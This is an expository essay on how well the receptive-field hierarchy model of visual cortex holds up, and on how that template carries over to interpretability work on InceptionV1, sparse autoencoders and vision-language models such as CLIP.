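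The evidence for the hierarchy model is strongest for still pictures. In one experiment, ferrets were shown 500 photographs for a tenth of a second each. The best-predicted cell in the study was a simple cell. A purely linear receptive field predicted its responses with a correlation of 0.73, which accounts for about half the variance, and no photograph produced a wildly unexpected response from it. The results are worse for moving natural scenes. Stephen David and Jack Gallant fitted a model that covers both simple and complex cell behaviour to monkey neurons, using movies that imitate what the neuron would receive as the animal looks around. The model predicted about 40% of the explainable variance, which is the variance left after allowing for the neuron's own noise. A similar model managed about 10% in V4, a later visual area.

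In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Olshausen and David Field used figures like these to estimate how much of V1 researchers understood. Researchers had adequately sampled about 40% of V1's neurons, and their models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16%, which left roughly 85% unexplained. Olshausen also showed this calculation in the slides.

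The first fraction comes mainly from neurons that rarely fire. Experimenters find neurons by detecting their spikes as they lower an electrode, so they miss quiet ones. If firing rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one spike per second, and experimenters find only neurons that fire faster than the mean, 63% go unrecorded. The recorded neurons would average two spikes per second, twice the true average. Olshausen and Field estimated that 50 to 60% of neurons are missed this way, and added smaller allowances for neurons with weak electrical signals and neurons that did not respond to the test stimuli.

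The 85% figure is rough because it counts every unsampled neuron as wholly unexplained, though some may well behave like the sampled ones. It also equates failing to predict a neuron's firing with failing to understand its function. But the second fraction alone is a problem for using the model as a template, because receptive-field models left more than half of the response to natural movies unexplained even in cells that physiologists had chosen and studied for decades. Olshausen noted that the models missed some bursts of firing completely and predicted others that never occurred, so the errors were not just a matter of scale.

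### Surroundings and feedback

Part of the unexplained variance comes from stimuli outside the receptive field. James Knierim and David Van Essen showed monkeys a short line inside a neuron's receptive field and filled the area around it with other lines. The surrounding lines reduced the responses of 122 V1 cells by an average of 34%. In 41% of the cells, the amount of suppression depended on the orientation of the surrounding lines, and most of these cells fired more when the central line differed in orientation from the lines around it than when it matched them.

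Cagnol, Antolík and colleagues (2025), in *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex*, measured the input a neuron receives from around its receptive field before it fires. They recorded the membrane potential of 33 complex and 16 simple cells in cats. They showed each cell drifting gratings shaped like discs of increasing size, and like rings with holes matching the discs. They found the disc that gave the largest response, then showed only the ring that begins where this disc ends. If the receptive field had a fixed edge, this ring should not affect the membrane potential.

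The ring's response averaged only 6% of the peak in simple cells and in complex cells of the deep layers, but 50% in complex cells of the upper layers. In one of these upper-layer cells, the best disc was 1.8° across, and the ring outside it still raised the membrane potential by 9 mV. But enlarging the disc to cover the same area reduced the response. The same stimulus can therefore excite a cell when it appears alone and suppress the cell when something else is in the centre. The difference between layers barely showed in the cells' spikes, which is why recordings from outside the cell had missed it. Measuring only a neuron's spikes will give a smaller receptive field than measuring its inputs.

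Much of the input to V1 comes from other cortical cells. According to anatomical counts that Olshausen cited, the geniculate body supplies less than 5% of the excitatory synapses in layer 4, the main entry layer of V1. Physiologists estimated that geniculate input still accounts for up to 35% of the response. The rest comes from neighbouring cells, other layers, and later visual areas that send signals back. In V4, attention changes a neuron's average firing rate, preferred orientation, and preferred stripe width. A feedforward network has no mechanism for changing a cell's preferences in this way, because its weights fix them.

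### Letting a network find the preferred image

Much of the classical picture comes from experiments with bars and gratings, which can reveal only the preferences that the experimenter thought to test. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues published a method, called an inception loop, that searches for a neuron's preferred image without choosing the shapes in advance. They recorded thousands of neurons in mouse V1 while the animals viewed natural images, and trained a deep network to predict each neuron's response. They then adjusted the pixels of an image to maximize the predicted response of a given neuron. To check that the resulting images weren't quirks of the network, they showed them to the mice and recorded the same neurons again. The neurons responded more strongly to these images than to the control stimuli.

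Many of these preferred images contained corners, curves and checkerboard-like textures, which are common in natural scenes, rather than the striped patches that textbook simple cells prefer. A large survey of the mouse visual cortex by the Allen Institute also found many cells that did not fit the textbook description. Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought* quoted Saskia de Vries, who led the survey, as saying that cells of the classical kind are "a very small fraction of all neurons in the cortex".

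A single preferred image doesn't show which changes a neuron tolerates. Zhiwei Ding and colleagues (2023) therefore used the same loop to search for sets of images that all strongly excite one mouse neuron but differ from each other as much as possible. For a perfect simple cell, the images should be nearly identical, while for a perfect complex cell, the stripes should shift freely across the whole receptive field. Many neurons combined these properties. The pattern had to stay fixed in one part of the receptive field, but a texture could shift within the other part without affecting the response. Ding and colleagues suggested that such neurons could help detect the border between an object and a background with a different texture.

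This result fits poorly with the neocognitron, where a cell is either selective at one exact place or tolerant across its field. It is less clear how far it applies to the cats and monkeys that Hubel and Wiesel studied, because mice have much coarser vision and their V1 may do work that later areas do in primates. Monkeys do show a milder version of the first finding. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared two kinds of network that predict macaque V1 responses. One kind started from striped filters, and the other from a more varied set learned by sparse coding, which rebuilds each image from a few active elements. The varied filters gave much better predictions, especially for neurons that earlier tests had marked as selective for complex patterns.

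### Lindeberg's explanation of the variety

Variety among simple cells can fit the classical picture. Lindeberg (2025), in *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex*, argued that a well-designed visual system should have it. When an observer walks towards an object, the object's image grows, so a receptive field of a given size covers a smaller part of the object and responds differently. A larger copy of the same field now gives (with suitable scaling) the response that the smaller one gave before, so a later stage can match the two views. Lindeberg calls a family of receptive fields with this property covariant, while machine-learning researchers usually call it equivariant.

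He applied the argument to changes in viewing distance, viewing angle, relative motion, and how fast an event unfolds. Together, these changes imply that the receptive fields of simple cells should vary along seven parameters. The four spatial parameters are size, orientation, elongation, and one further degree of freedom in shape. The other three are the direction and speed of the preferred motion and the duration of the response.

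A cell-plane contains a copy of one detector for every shift of the image. This is the simplest case of having a copy of a detector for each way an image can change. On Lindeberg's account, Fukushima should also have included copies for changes in size and viewing angle.

The theory derives what the cortex ought to contain from what would be useful, so it needs measurements to confirm it. Lindeberg claims only partial support from existing recordings and proposes new ones. He also allows for an alternative in which V1 holds only the smallest and briefest receptive fields and later areas build the larger ones by smoothing. This makes the prediction about size harder to refute, since either a wide or a narrow range of sizes in V1 would fit one version of the theory. The theory concerns idealised linear fields, so it does not address the corners and half-fixed fields found in mice.

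### The five commitments in the cortex

The growth of receptive fields with depth is the best-supported part of the hierarchy model, but the neocognitron's strict receptive-field boundaries do not match the cortex. A V1 neuron has a region where a stimulus can make it fire, and a wider region where a stimulus can alter the firing or shift the membrane potential. Anyone looking for bounded receptive fields should therefore say in advance which region they will measure, because the sizes can differ by a large factor.

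The model's assumption that each unit detects one pattern is roughly right. A simple cell's map shows which stimulus excites it most, and the ferret photographs gave no sign of a cell with several unrelated preferred stimuli. But a cell's behaviour changes with contrast, surroundings and attention, so the pattern assigned to it summarises its behaviour under particular conditions. The model's separation of selectivity from tolerance is also approximate. Both operations exist in V1, and the energy model describes tolerance fairly well in the cat, but individual cells mix the two in all proportions.

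The neocognitron uses the same detector at every position, which was partly an engineering choice. The cortex repeats similar sets of orientation detectors across the visual field, but they are far from exact copies. For example, receptive fields near the centre of gaze are much smaller than those at the edge. Experience could make the detectors similar without shared weights, if similar edges appear throughout natural scenes and neurons in different places learn from them separately. Fukushima's exact copying was a hypothesis about the brain with little evidence behind it, but it lets the network detect a pattern at positions where the pattern never appeared in training.

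The model's last assumption, that later features are built from earlier ones by readable weights, has the weakest support. Hubel and Wiesel's evidence for the wiring was indirect, and most of the synapses since counted in V1 belong to loops and lateral connections that their diagrams leave out. In such a circuit, listing a cell's inputs is not enough to explain its response, because many of those inputs depend on the cell's own output. The neocognitron is readable largely because Fukushima omitted those connections. Feedforward artificial networks also omit them, so the template may describe these networks better than it describes the cortex in this respect.

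## What the template explained in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks inherited much of the neocognitron's design. A convolutional layer, like a cell-plane, applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input. Researchers have taken the comparison with the visual cortex further in the convolutional network InceptionV1 than in any other network, mostly in work from 2020 and 2021.

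### From the neocognitron to AlexNet

At the end of the 1980s, LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a network to read handwritten zip codes. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* called its structure "reminiscent of the Neocognitron". The first layer had four feature maps (another name for cell-planes). Every unit in a map applied the same 25 weights and one bias to a 5 by 5 patch of the image. The second layer averaged each 2 by 2 block of a map, halving its resolution. Two more layers repeated this pair with 12 maps, and the last layer fed ten output units, one for each digit. The network had 2,578 independent parameters, less than a tenth of the neocognitron's, and misread 3.4% of the test digits.

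Fukushima's S-cells learned through competition, without labels. The main change LeCun's group made was to train the network with backpropagation instead. This method compares the network's output with the correct label, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

Training with backpropagation made the network harder to interpret. In the neocognitron, an S-cell's excitatory weights are a copy of the pattern it has learned, and none of them is negative. Backpropagation can produce weights of either sign, and it does not favour units that respond to a single pattern. The wiring still guarantees bounded receptive fields and the same detector at every position. But researchers had to examine the trained network to find out whether each unit stands for one pattern and whether a person can understand how later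 features use earlier ones.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) used the same ingredients on a far larger scale. Its network, AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and learned to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Some of AlexNet's five convolutional layers feed into max-pooling, which passes on only the largest response in each neighbourhood. Max-pooling is closer than averaging to what a C-cell does, since a C-cell responds if any of its S-cells does. The correct class was among AlexNet's top five predictions for 81% of the test images, considerably more than for earlier systems.

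### Oriented filters and "complex Gabors"

Two years later, Google researchers built InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A group based mainly at OpenAI set out to explain it neuron by neuron in the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series with the claim that networks consist of understandable features, joined by weights into understandable "circuits". These articles use "neuron" to mean a whole feature map, with all its positions. By this count, the first five layers of InceptionV1 have 1,056 neurons, compared with 24 planes in each layer of the neocognitron.

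Most first-layer neurons are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges, much like the map of a simple cell's receptive field. Networks learn these filters while training to classify photographs, and the Circuits researchers found them in the first layer of every vision model they examined. InceptionV1's filters are rather messy, perhaps because the training methods of 2014 did not adjust the earliest layers well. Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, so one has light stripes where the other has dark ones.

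In the second layer, the researchers found neurons they named "complex Gabors", after complex cells. Each responds to an edge of one orientation, largely regardless of the edge's exact position or which side is darker. It has positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including both members of the opposite pairs.

This wiring is closer to the energy model than to Fukushima's C-cell, which cannot respond alike to a light bar and a dark bar. But a complex Gabor has only one weight for each first-layer neuron, so it can't combine responses from different positions. A max-pooling step between the two layers combines them instead. InceptionV1 therefore gets some of its tolerance from fixed pooling, as the neocognitron does, and some from learned weights, which the neocognitron uses only for selectivity.

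### Testing whether a curve detector detects curves

The third layer combines Gabor filters into detectors of lines, corners and very small curves. Ten neurons in the fifth layer, 3b, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly to a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) used these neurons as a test case because interpretability researchers disagreed about whether neurons respond to properties that people can name or only to things that correlate with them.

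*Curve Detectors* tested one neuron, 3b:379, most closely. The first test used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. It produced curves every time, even when the procedure was rewarded for producing varied images. This shows that curves cause the neuron to fire, but the strongest stimulus may not be typical of what activates it in practice.

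3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The images that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves, but those that activated it weakly were less reliably so. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output.

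Cammarata and colleagues attributed the other 45% to noisy images and to faint curves that the labeller had missed. They supported this with pictures of whatever had excited the neuron in each image, many of which did show faint curves. But the method builds the pictures from the neuron's inputs, which are mainly smaller curve and line detectors, so they would tend to contain curves anyway. The labelling shows that strong activations mean curves, but it is less convincing about weak ones.

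The researchers also borrowed two tests from visual neuroscience. When they rotated an image that activated one curve detector, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation took over. They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised the response to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles had a weaker effect than smooth arcs. But barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the response by several standard deviations. An S-cell's response is much steadier because it varies smoothly with the similarity between the input and the stored pattern.

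### Reading one set of weights

The curve detectors in 3b take their input from layer 3a, which already contains smaller and cruder ones. Each pair of neurons in the two layers has a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. If $a_k(p)$ is the activation of 3a neuron $k$ at position $p$, a neuron in 3b gives

$$y(p)=\max\Big(0,\ b+\sum_k\sum_d W_k(d)\,a_k(p+d)\Big)$$

where $d$ runs over the 25 offsets and $b$ is a constant bias. Olah and colleagues looked at the grid that connects a small curve detector to a large one of the same orientation. The large positive weights lie along an arc, in the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. A positive weight in this grid means that a small curve of this orientation, at this point, is evidence for the large curve. In the grid from the small detector of the opposite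 orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

As an invented example of how the two grids work together, suppose the arc covers five positions, the weights along it are 1 for the matching detector and −1 for the opposite one, and the bias is −2.

| Input | From the matching detector | From the opposite detector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| the complete arc | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| the arc with two of its five positions hidden | 3 | 0 | 1 |
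| a straight line that activates both detectors at 0.3 in three positions | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| a curve bending the other way, across three positions | 0 | −3 | 0 |

A cell in the neocognitron's second S-layer has the same kind of 5 by 5 map for each earlier feature as the InceptionV1 neuron, and a person reads it the same way. The inhibition differs in that anything in the patch outside the neocognitron's stored pattern counts equally against a match, while InceptionV1 has separate negative weights for each earlier neuron. This makes InceptionV1's rule more specific but longer to write down.

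The grids are a slight simplification. InceptionV1 reduces the output of 3a to fewer channels before it applies the 5 by 5 weights. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the threshold between them. They also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested the reading by setting the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found. Its artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations roughly as the real ones did. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because a badly mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to produce neurons that behave so similarly. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but the small weights the researchers left out could still matter for other images.

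In the grids, the pattern of weights also rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next, a regularity that Fukushima did not build in. The architecture copies each detector across positions, but training alone produced these rotated copies. They are an example of the covariance that Lindeberg expects of simple cells, here under rotation rather than changes in viewing distance.

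### Features the cortex did and did not suggest

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that physiologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, so anyone using the visual cortex as a guide to the network might have looked for them. High-low frequency detectors were a surprise. These neurons respond when one side of the receptive field contains fine detail and the other side only coarse detail, which often happens where a sharp object stands against a blurred background. Like curve detectors, they form a family covering different orientations, and later layers use them to detect object boundaries. They somewhat resemble the half-fixed receptive fields that Ding and colleagues found in mice.

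Olah and colleagues saw both families in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. They suspected that most vision networks learn similar features, but called their evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the networks systematically.

### Dog heads facing left and right

About a tenth of the classes that InceptionV1 distinguishes are dog breeds, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit of these neurons through four layers. In the first three, one group of neurons responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right. Each group combines parts detected in its own earlier layers into a more complete head, and inhibits the other group. Neurons in the fourth layer have positive weights from both groups and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

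The positions of the weights make sense too. One neuron in each group responds to a head joined to a neck, and it has positive weights for the head only on the side where the head should be. This order surprised the researchers, who thought the network could easily have learned to detect eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. Some parts of the head also feed the later neurons directly, without passing through this circuit. In this first article the account rests on reading the weights, and the researchers planned to check it by editing them.

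In outline this is Hubel and Wiesel's scheme again, with selective detectors first and a tolerant one that pools them. But a C-cell pools one pattern at several places through fixed connections, while this circuit pools two different patterns through learned ones. The neocognitron's S-cells, the only ones with learned weights, could not do the same, because an S-cell that has learned two patterns equally well responds to neither if they have no active inputs in common. A neuron in InceptionV1 has no such restriction. If $L$ and $R$ are the activations of the left-facing and right-facing detectors, then

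$$y=\max(0,\ L+R-0.5)$$

is positive when either of them is fully active. The Circuits researchers called this pattern "unioning over cases". The complex Gabors are an earlier example, with the two contrasts as the cases.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The same arithmetic works when the cases are unrelated. Neuron 4e:55, in layer 4e, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, with no sign of a shape common to all three. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. They differ from the dog-head neurons in that a person recognises "dog's head" as one thing, a difference that does not show in the form of the weights.

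Neurons with several meanings make a circuit hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations, and we can infer little about any one of them from its size.

Polysemantic neurons can appear even after a network has separated the features they mix. Layer 4c has a neuron that detects cars, with positive weights for windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no neuron for cars alone and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together. They called it superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

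### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in 3b cover most orientations, but Cammarata and colleagues found two wide gaps and some smaller ones. They noted that the layer's "double curve" neurons, each of which responds to two quite different orientations, help to fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same network. These rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction and can involve many neurons. When Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves, some features matched the known curve detectors and others responded to orientations those detectors did not cover. The network had represented these curves in combinations of neurons, so they could not be found by examining one neuron at a time.

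One double-curve neuron, 3b:359, split mainly into three features: a detector for each of its two curves, and another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder. When Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two strengthened, as one would expect if it was a leftover mixture of them. The Circuits researchers had been unable to categorise another neuron, number 44 in the second layer. It split into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabors.

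These are selected examples, and Gorton described the work as a very early report. From 3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 runs several convolutions of different sizes side by side, and the first autoencoders covered only one of these branches at a time. Later ones trained on the whole of 3b showed that many features spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch, so the best-studied neurons in the network may have been unusually easy to find.

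### One curve variable or many detectors

More recent work has extended this approach to later layers. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found features in layer 4b for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed a feature in 4c that responds to animal faces, which feeds features in 4d for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs. Bozoukov traced these links by removing a feature's activation and seeing what changed most in the next layer. This goes further than reading the weights, and the result looks much like the dog-head circuit, though it is only one example.

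Some of Gorton's extra curve detectors may be finer divisions of a single variable, orientation. Orientation is continuous, and an autoencoder can divide a continuous variable as finely as its dictionary allows. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes autoencoders trained only on points on a circle, which could use dozens of features, each covering a short arc, before extra ones stopped improving the result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similar fragments in practice. This explanation does not apply to neuron 44, because colour contrast and brightness gradients are not neighbouring values of one variable.

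Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, with Cammarata among the authors, argued that InceptionV1's curve neurons all read from a single continuous structure. A simple case shows how this could work. If a layer represents a curve of orientation $\varphi$ by the two numbers $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, a later neuron can obtain a detector for any orientation $\varphi_i$ with fixed weights, because

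$$\cos(\varphi-\varphi_i)=\cos\varphi_i\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi_i\sin\varphi$$

A threshold then silences the neuron for orientations far from $\varphi_i$. Two numbers are enough to compute the outputs of ten or a hundred curve detectors. The structure in InceptionV1 also has components that vary faster with orientation, which would allow more sharply tuned detectors.

To find such structures, Fel and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's single directions with small blocks of directions. The length of the activation within a block shows how strongly something is present, and its position within the block shows which version it is. They linked the idea to the energy model, whose pair of filters works like one such block. On artificial data built from known curved structures, blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each structure, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. Good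 results were expected there because the data followed the method's assumption, but blocks also described the activations of DINOv3, a modern vision transformer, more compactly.

If the curve neurons do share one continuous variable, someone who expects a separate unit for each orientation, as in the neocognitron, will find as many curve detectors as the chosen dictionary can hold. The number of detectors would then be weak evidence of how the network represents curves.

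## Choosing what to count as a feature in a transformer

For InceptionV1, the feature maps were the obvious units to start with, although some turned out to mix several features. A transformer has no equally obvious choice. The main candidates are residual stream coordinates, MLP neurons, and directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from the activations. Tests of the five commitments can give different results for each candidate, so the choice has to come before the tests.

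### Residual-stream coordinates and MLP neurons

In the language model of Gemma 3 4B, each token is a list of 2,560 numbers, and it is tempting to examine them one at a time. But these coordinates are arbitrary. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Suppose someone picks a rotation $R$ of the 2,560-dimensional space, then replaces every $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$ and every $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$. The stream now holds $Rx$ where it used to hold $x$, but each layer still receives the same input:

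$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rx)=W_{\text{in}}x$$

The rotated model gives the same answers as the original, although every coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. If coordinate 1,204 detected wheels in the original, it probably detects nothing in particular in the rotated model.

Normalisation complicates this slightly. Transformers rescale each token to a standard length, which a rotation does not affect, but they also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, so a rotation requires a matching adjustment to these factors. Training may also make a few coordinates distinctive, because common optimisers adapt the step size for each weight separately. Comparing the coordinates with random directions can test for this.

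Unlike coordinates of the residual stream, MLP neurons have a special status because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and the function sets negative values to zero, giving (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45°, they become (1.41, 0), which the function doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation therefore changes what the layer computes. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons during training, but does not guarantee it.

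### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is what makes neurons hard to read. The smallest example has two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative, and three features, A, B and C. Each feature has a direction of length 1 in the plane, at 120° to the other two:

$$d_A=(1,\,0),\qquad d_B=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_C=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

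A later layer can measure each feature by taking the dot product of the two neurons' values with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | A measured | B measured | C measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
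| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the measurement is exact. When two are present, each is measured at half its strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of images, independently of the others, only about 1% of images with at least one of them have more than one. If each is present in 30% of images, the share rises to 33%.

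Neither neuron has a single meaning. Sorting images by neuron 1's activation would put those with A at one end and a mix of those with B and C at the other, even though the layer represents the three features distinctly.

The angle between two features does not show how much they disturb each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, multiply the overlap of two directions by the average product of the features' strengths, $z_i$ and $z_j$:

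$$I_{ij}=(d_i\cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$$

For A and B, each present at full strength in 1% of images, this is −0.5 × 0.0001, or −0.00005. InceptionV1 could represent cars and dogs with the same neurons for the same reason.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

To recover A, B and C from the activations alone, we need a method that looks for directions instead of accepting the neurons. It comes from vision science. In 1996 Olshausen and Field looked for a set of patterns $\phi_i$ from which they could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. Their method, sparse coding, minimises

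$$\Big\lVert I-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch $I$, and the second is a penalty on the coefficients $a_i$, such as $S(a)=|a|$. For each patch, the method solves for the coefficients, then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. The patterns began as noise and became small and striped, with various orientations, positions and sizes, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

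An SAE does much the same to a vector of activations $x$, except that it computes the coefficients in one step:

$$z=\max\big(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_k z_kd_k$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k$, usually with every direction $d_k$ held at length 1. The dictionary usually has more directions than $x$ has coordinates. Some variants replace the penalty with a hard limit. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest coefficients for each input, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of $K$ per input across a batch. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones to encourage a hierarchy from general to specific features.

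The one-step encoder can be less accurate than sparse coding. When A and B are both present, sparse coding with a small penalty and nonnegative coefficients finds values close to (1, 1, 0). An SAE whose encoder reuses the three directions gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) and reconstructs a vector of half the correct length. Costa and Tolooshams show that training this restricted kind of SAE pushes features that are often active together towards right angles. The angles between SAE features therefore partly depend on the SAE's design.

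An SAE feature also consists of two vectors. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the feature is active, and $d_k$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Two features can add the same direction but be active on different images.

Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to pixels, without any brain recordings. The learned features' resemblance to simple cells suggested that V1 might encode images in a similar way, but it was not evidence about V1's wiring. SAEs work on activations, which brings them closer to the model, but much of the structure in activations comes from the images. If some trace of wheels survives in a layer, an SAE may find a "wheel" feature whether or not any later layer uses it. In an extreme case cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights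 and still got features with plausible explanations. Interpretable SAE features are therefore weak evidence that a model builds its features the way the neocognitron does.

### Readable features in CLIP

The case for SAEs in vision is strongest in work by Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They trained SAEs on CLIP, an encoder that matches images with text, as SigLIP does. They used the one token per image that summarises the whole picture. Their MonoSemanticity score measures how alike the images that activate a unit are. A separate vision network gives the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$, and the unit's activations $a_n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, weight each pair:

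$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_na_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_na_m}$$

The best of CLIP's original units scored 0.01 at each of the five stages tested. The best sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the dictionary was no larger than the original layer, and 1.00 when it was 64 times larger. At the last stage, about 90% of the features in an SAE the same size as the layer scored higher than the original units.

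The score seems to capture what people see in a unit's top images. Participants saw the 16 images that most activated one unit beside the 16 for another, and chose the set that looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 questions and 71 participants, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% for units with nearly equal scores to 94% for units whose scores were far apart.

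The comparison with the original units is less convincing because these were mostly coordinates of the residual stream, which nobody should expect to be readable. They also score lower because they are active on everything. Suppose 16 of 1,000 images are near-identical koalas that activate a coordinate at 1 after rescaling, while activations for the other, unrelated images are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Pairs of koalas then get only 0.1% of the total weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of unrelated images. An SAE feature that is 1 for the koalas and 0 for everything else scores nearly 1. Someone who saw only the top 16 images for each unit could not tell the two apart.

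Pach and colleagues also changed features inside a VLM, LLaVA. They inserted an SAE after its vision encoder, gave the model a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a "pencil" feature on every patch token, the poem's subject shifted from love to pencils. They then set each of 1,000 features in turn to a high value and asked for a one-word description of the blank image. The average similarity between the word and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of image and class name score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283. The language model responds to many of these features when they are set artificially high, though it may not rely on them in ordinary use.

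### Scores that disagree

If the usual scores all measured readability, they should rise and fall together. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 SAEs on patch tokens from three vision encoders and compared the scores with a more direct test. In this test, one model captions each square of a 4 by 4 grid over an image. A language model then receives the captions from five images, along with a feature's activations, and proposes what the feature detects. It uses this explanation to predict the feature's activations for ten new images from their captions. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

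Most of the standard scores correlated at most moderately with each other, and none correlated strongly with the explanation score. Three pairs of standard scores correlated strongly, but two of those correlations ran opposite to what theory predicts. For example, sparser SAEs had dictionaries whose directions overlapped more. The SAE with the highest MonoSemanticity score, 0.106, had an explanation score of only 0.16, while the one with the highest explanation score, 0.43, had a MonoSemanticity score of 0.001.

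These results need some caution. The human check of the explanation score covered only two features and 14 images, and its correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Captions also lose visual detail, so a feature for a precise edge might score badly even if it is easy to interpret. Nine of the SAEs were barely sparse, with about half of all features active at once.

The MonoSemanticity scores are also odd, because the sparsest SAE scored lowest for every encoder and dataset, whereas Pach and colleagues found that sparsity raised the score. The equation printed in their paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which would give any sparse feature a score near zero. If Chiaburu and colleagues used the equation as printed, it explains part of the disagreement.

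Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found a separate problem with MonoSemanticity in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, which is that it barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. They started instead from photographs that people had labelled, such as birds with a striped belly. For each label, they looked for up to three SAE features that together were active on the images with that label. They then used an image editor to change only one attribute of a picture. If the features for "striped" switch on in 60% of the edits that add stripes, and those for "solid" switch off in 50% of the same edits, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test.

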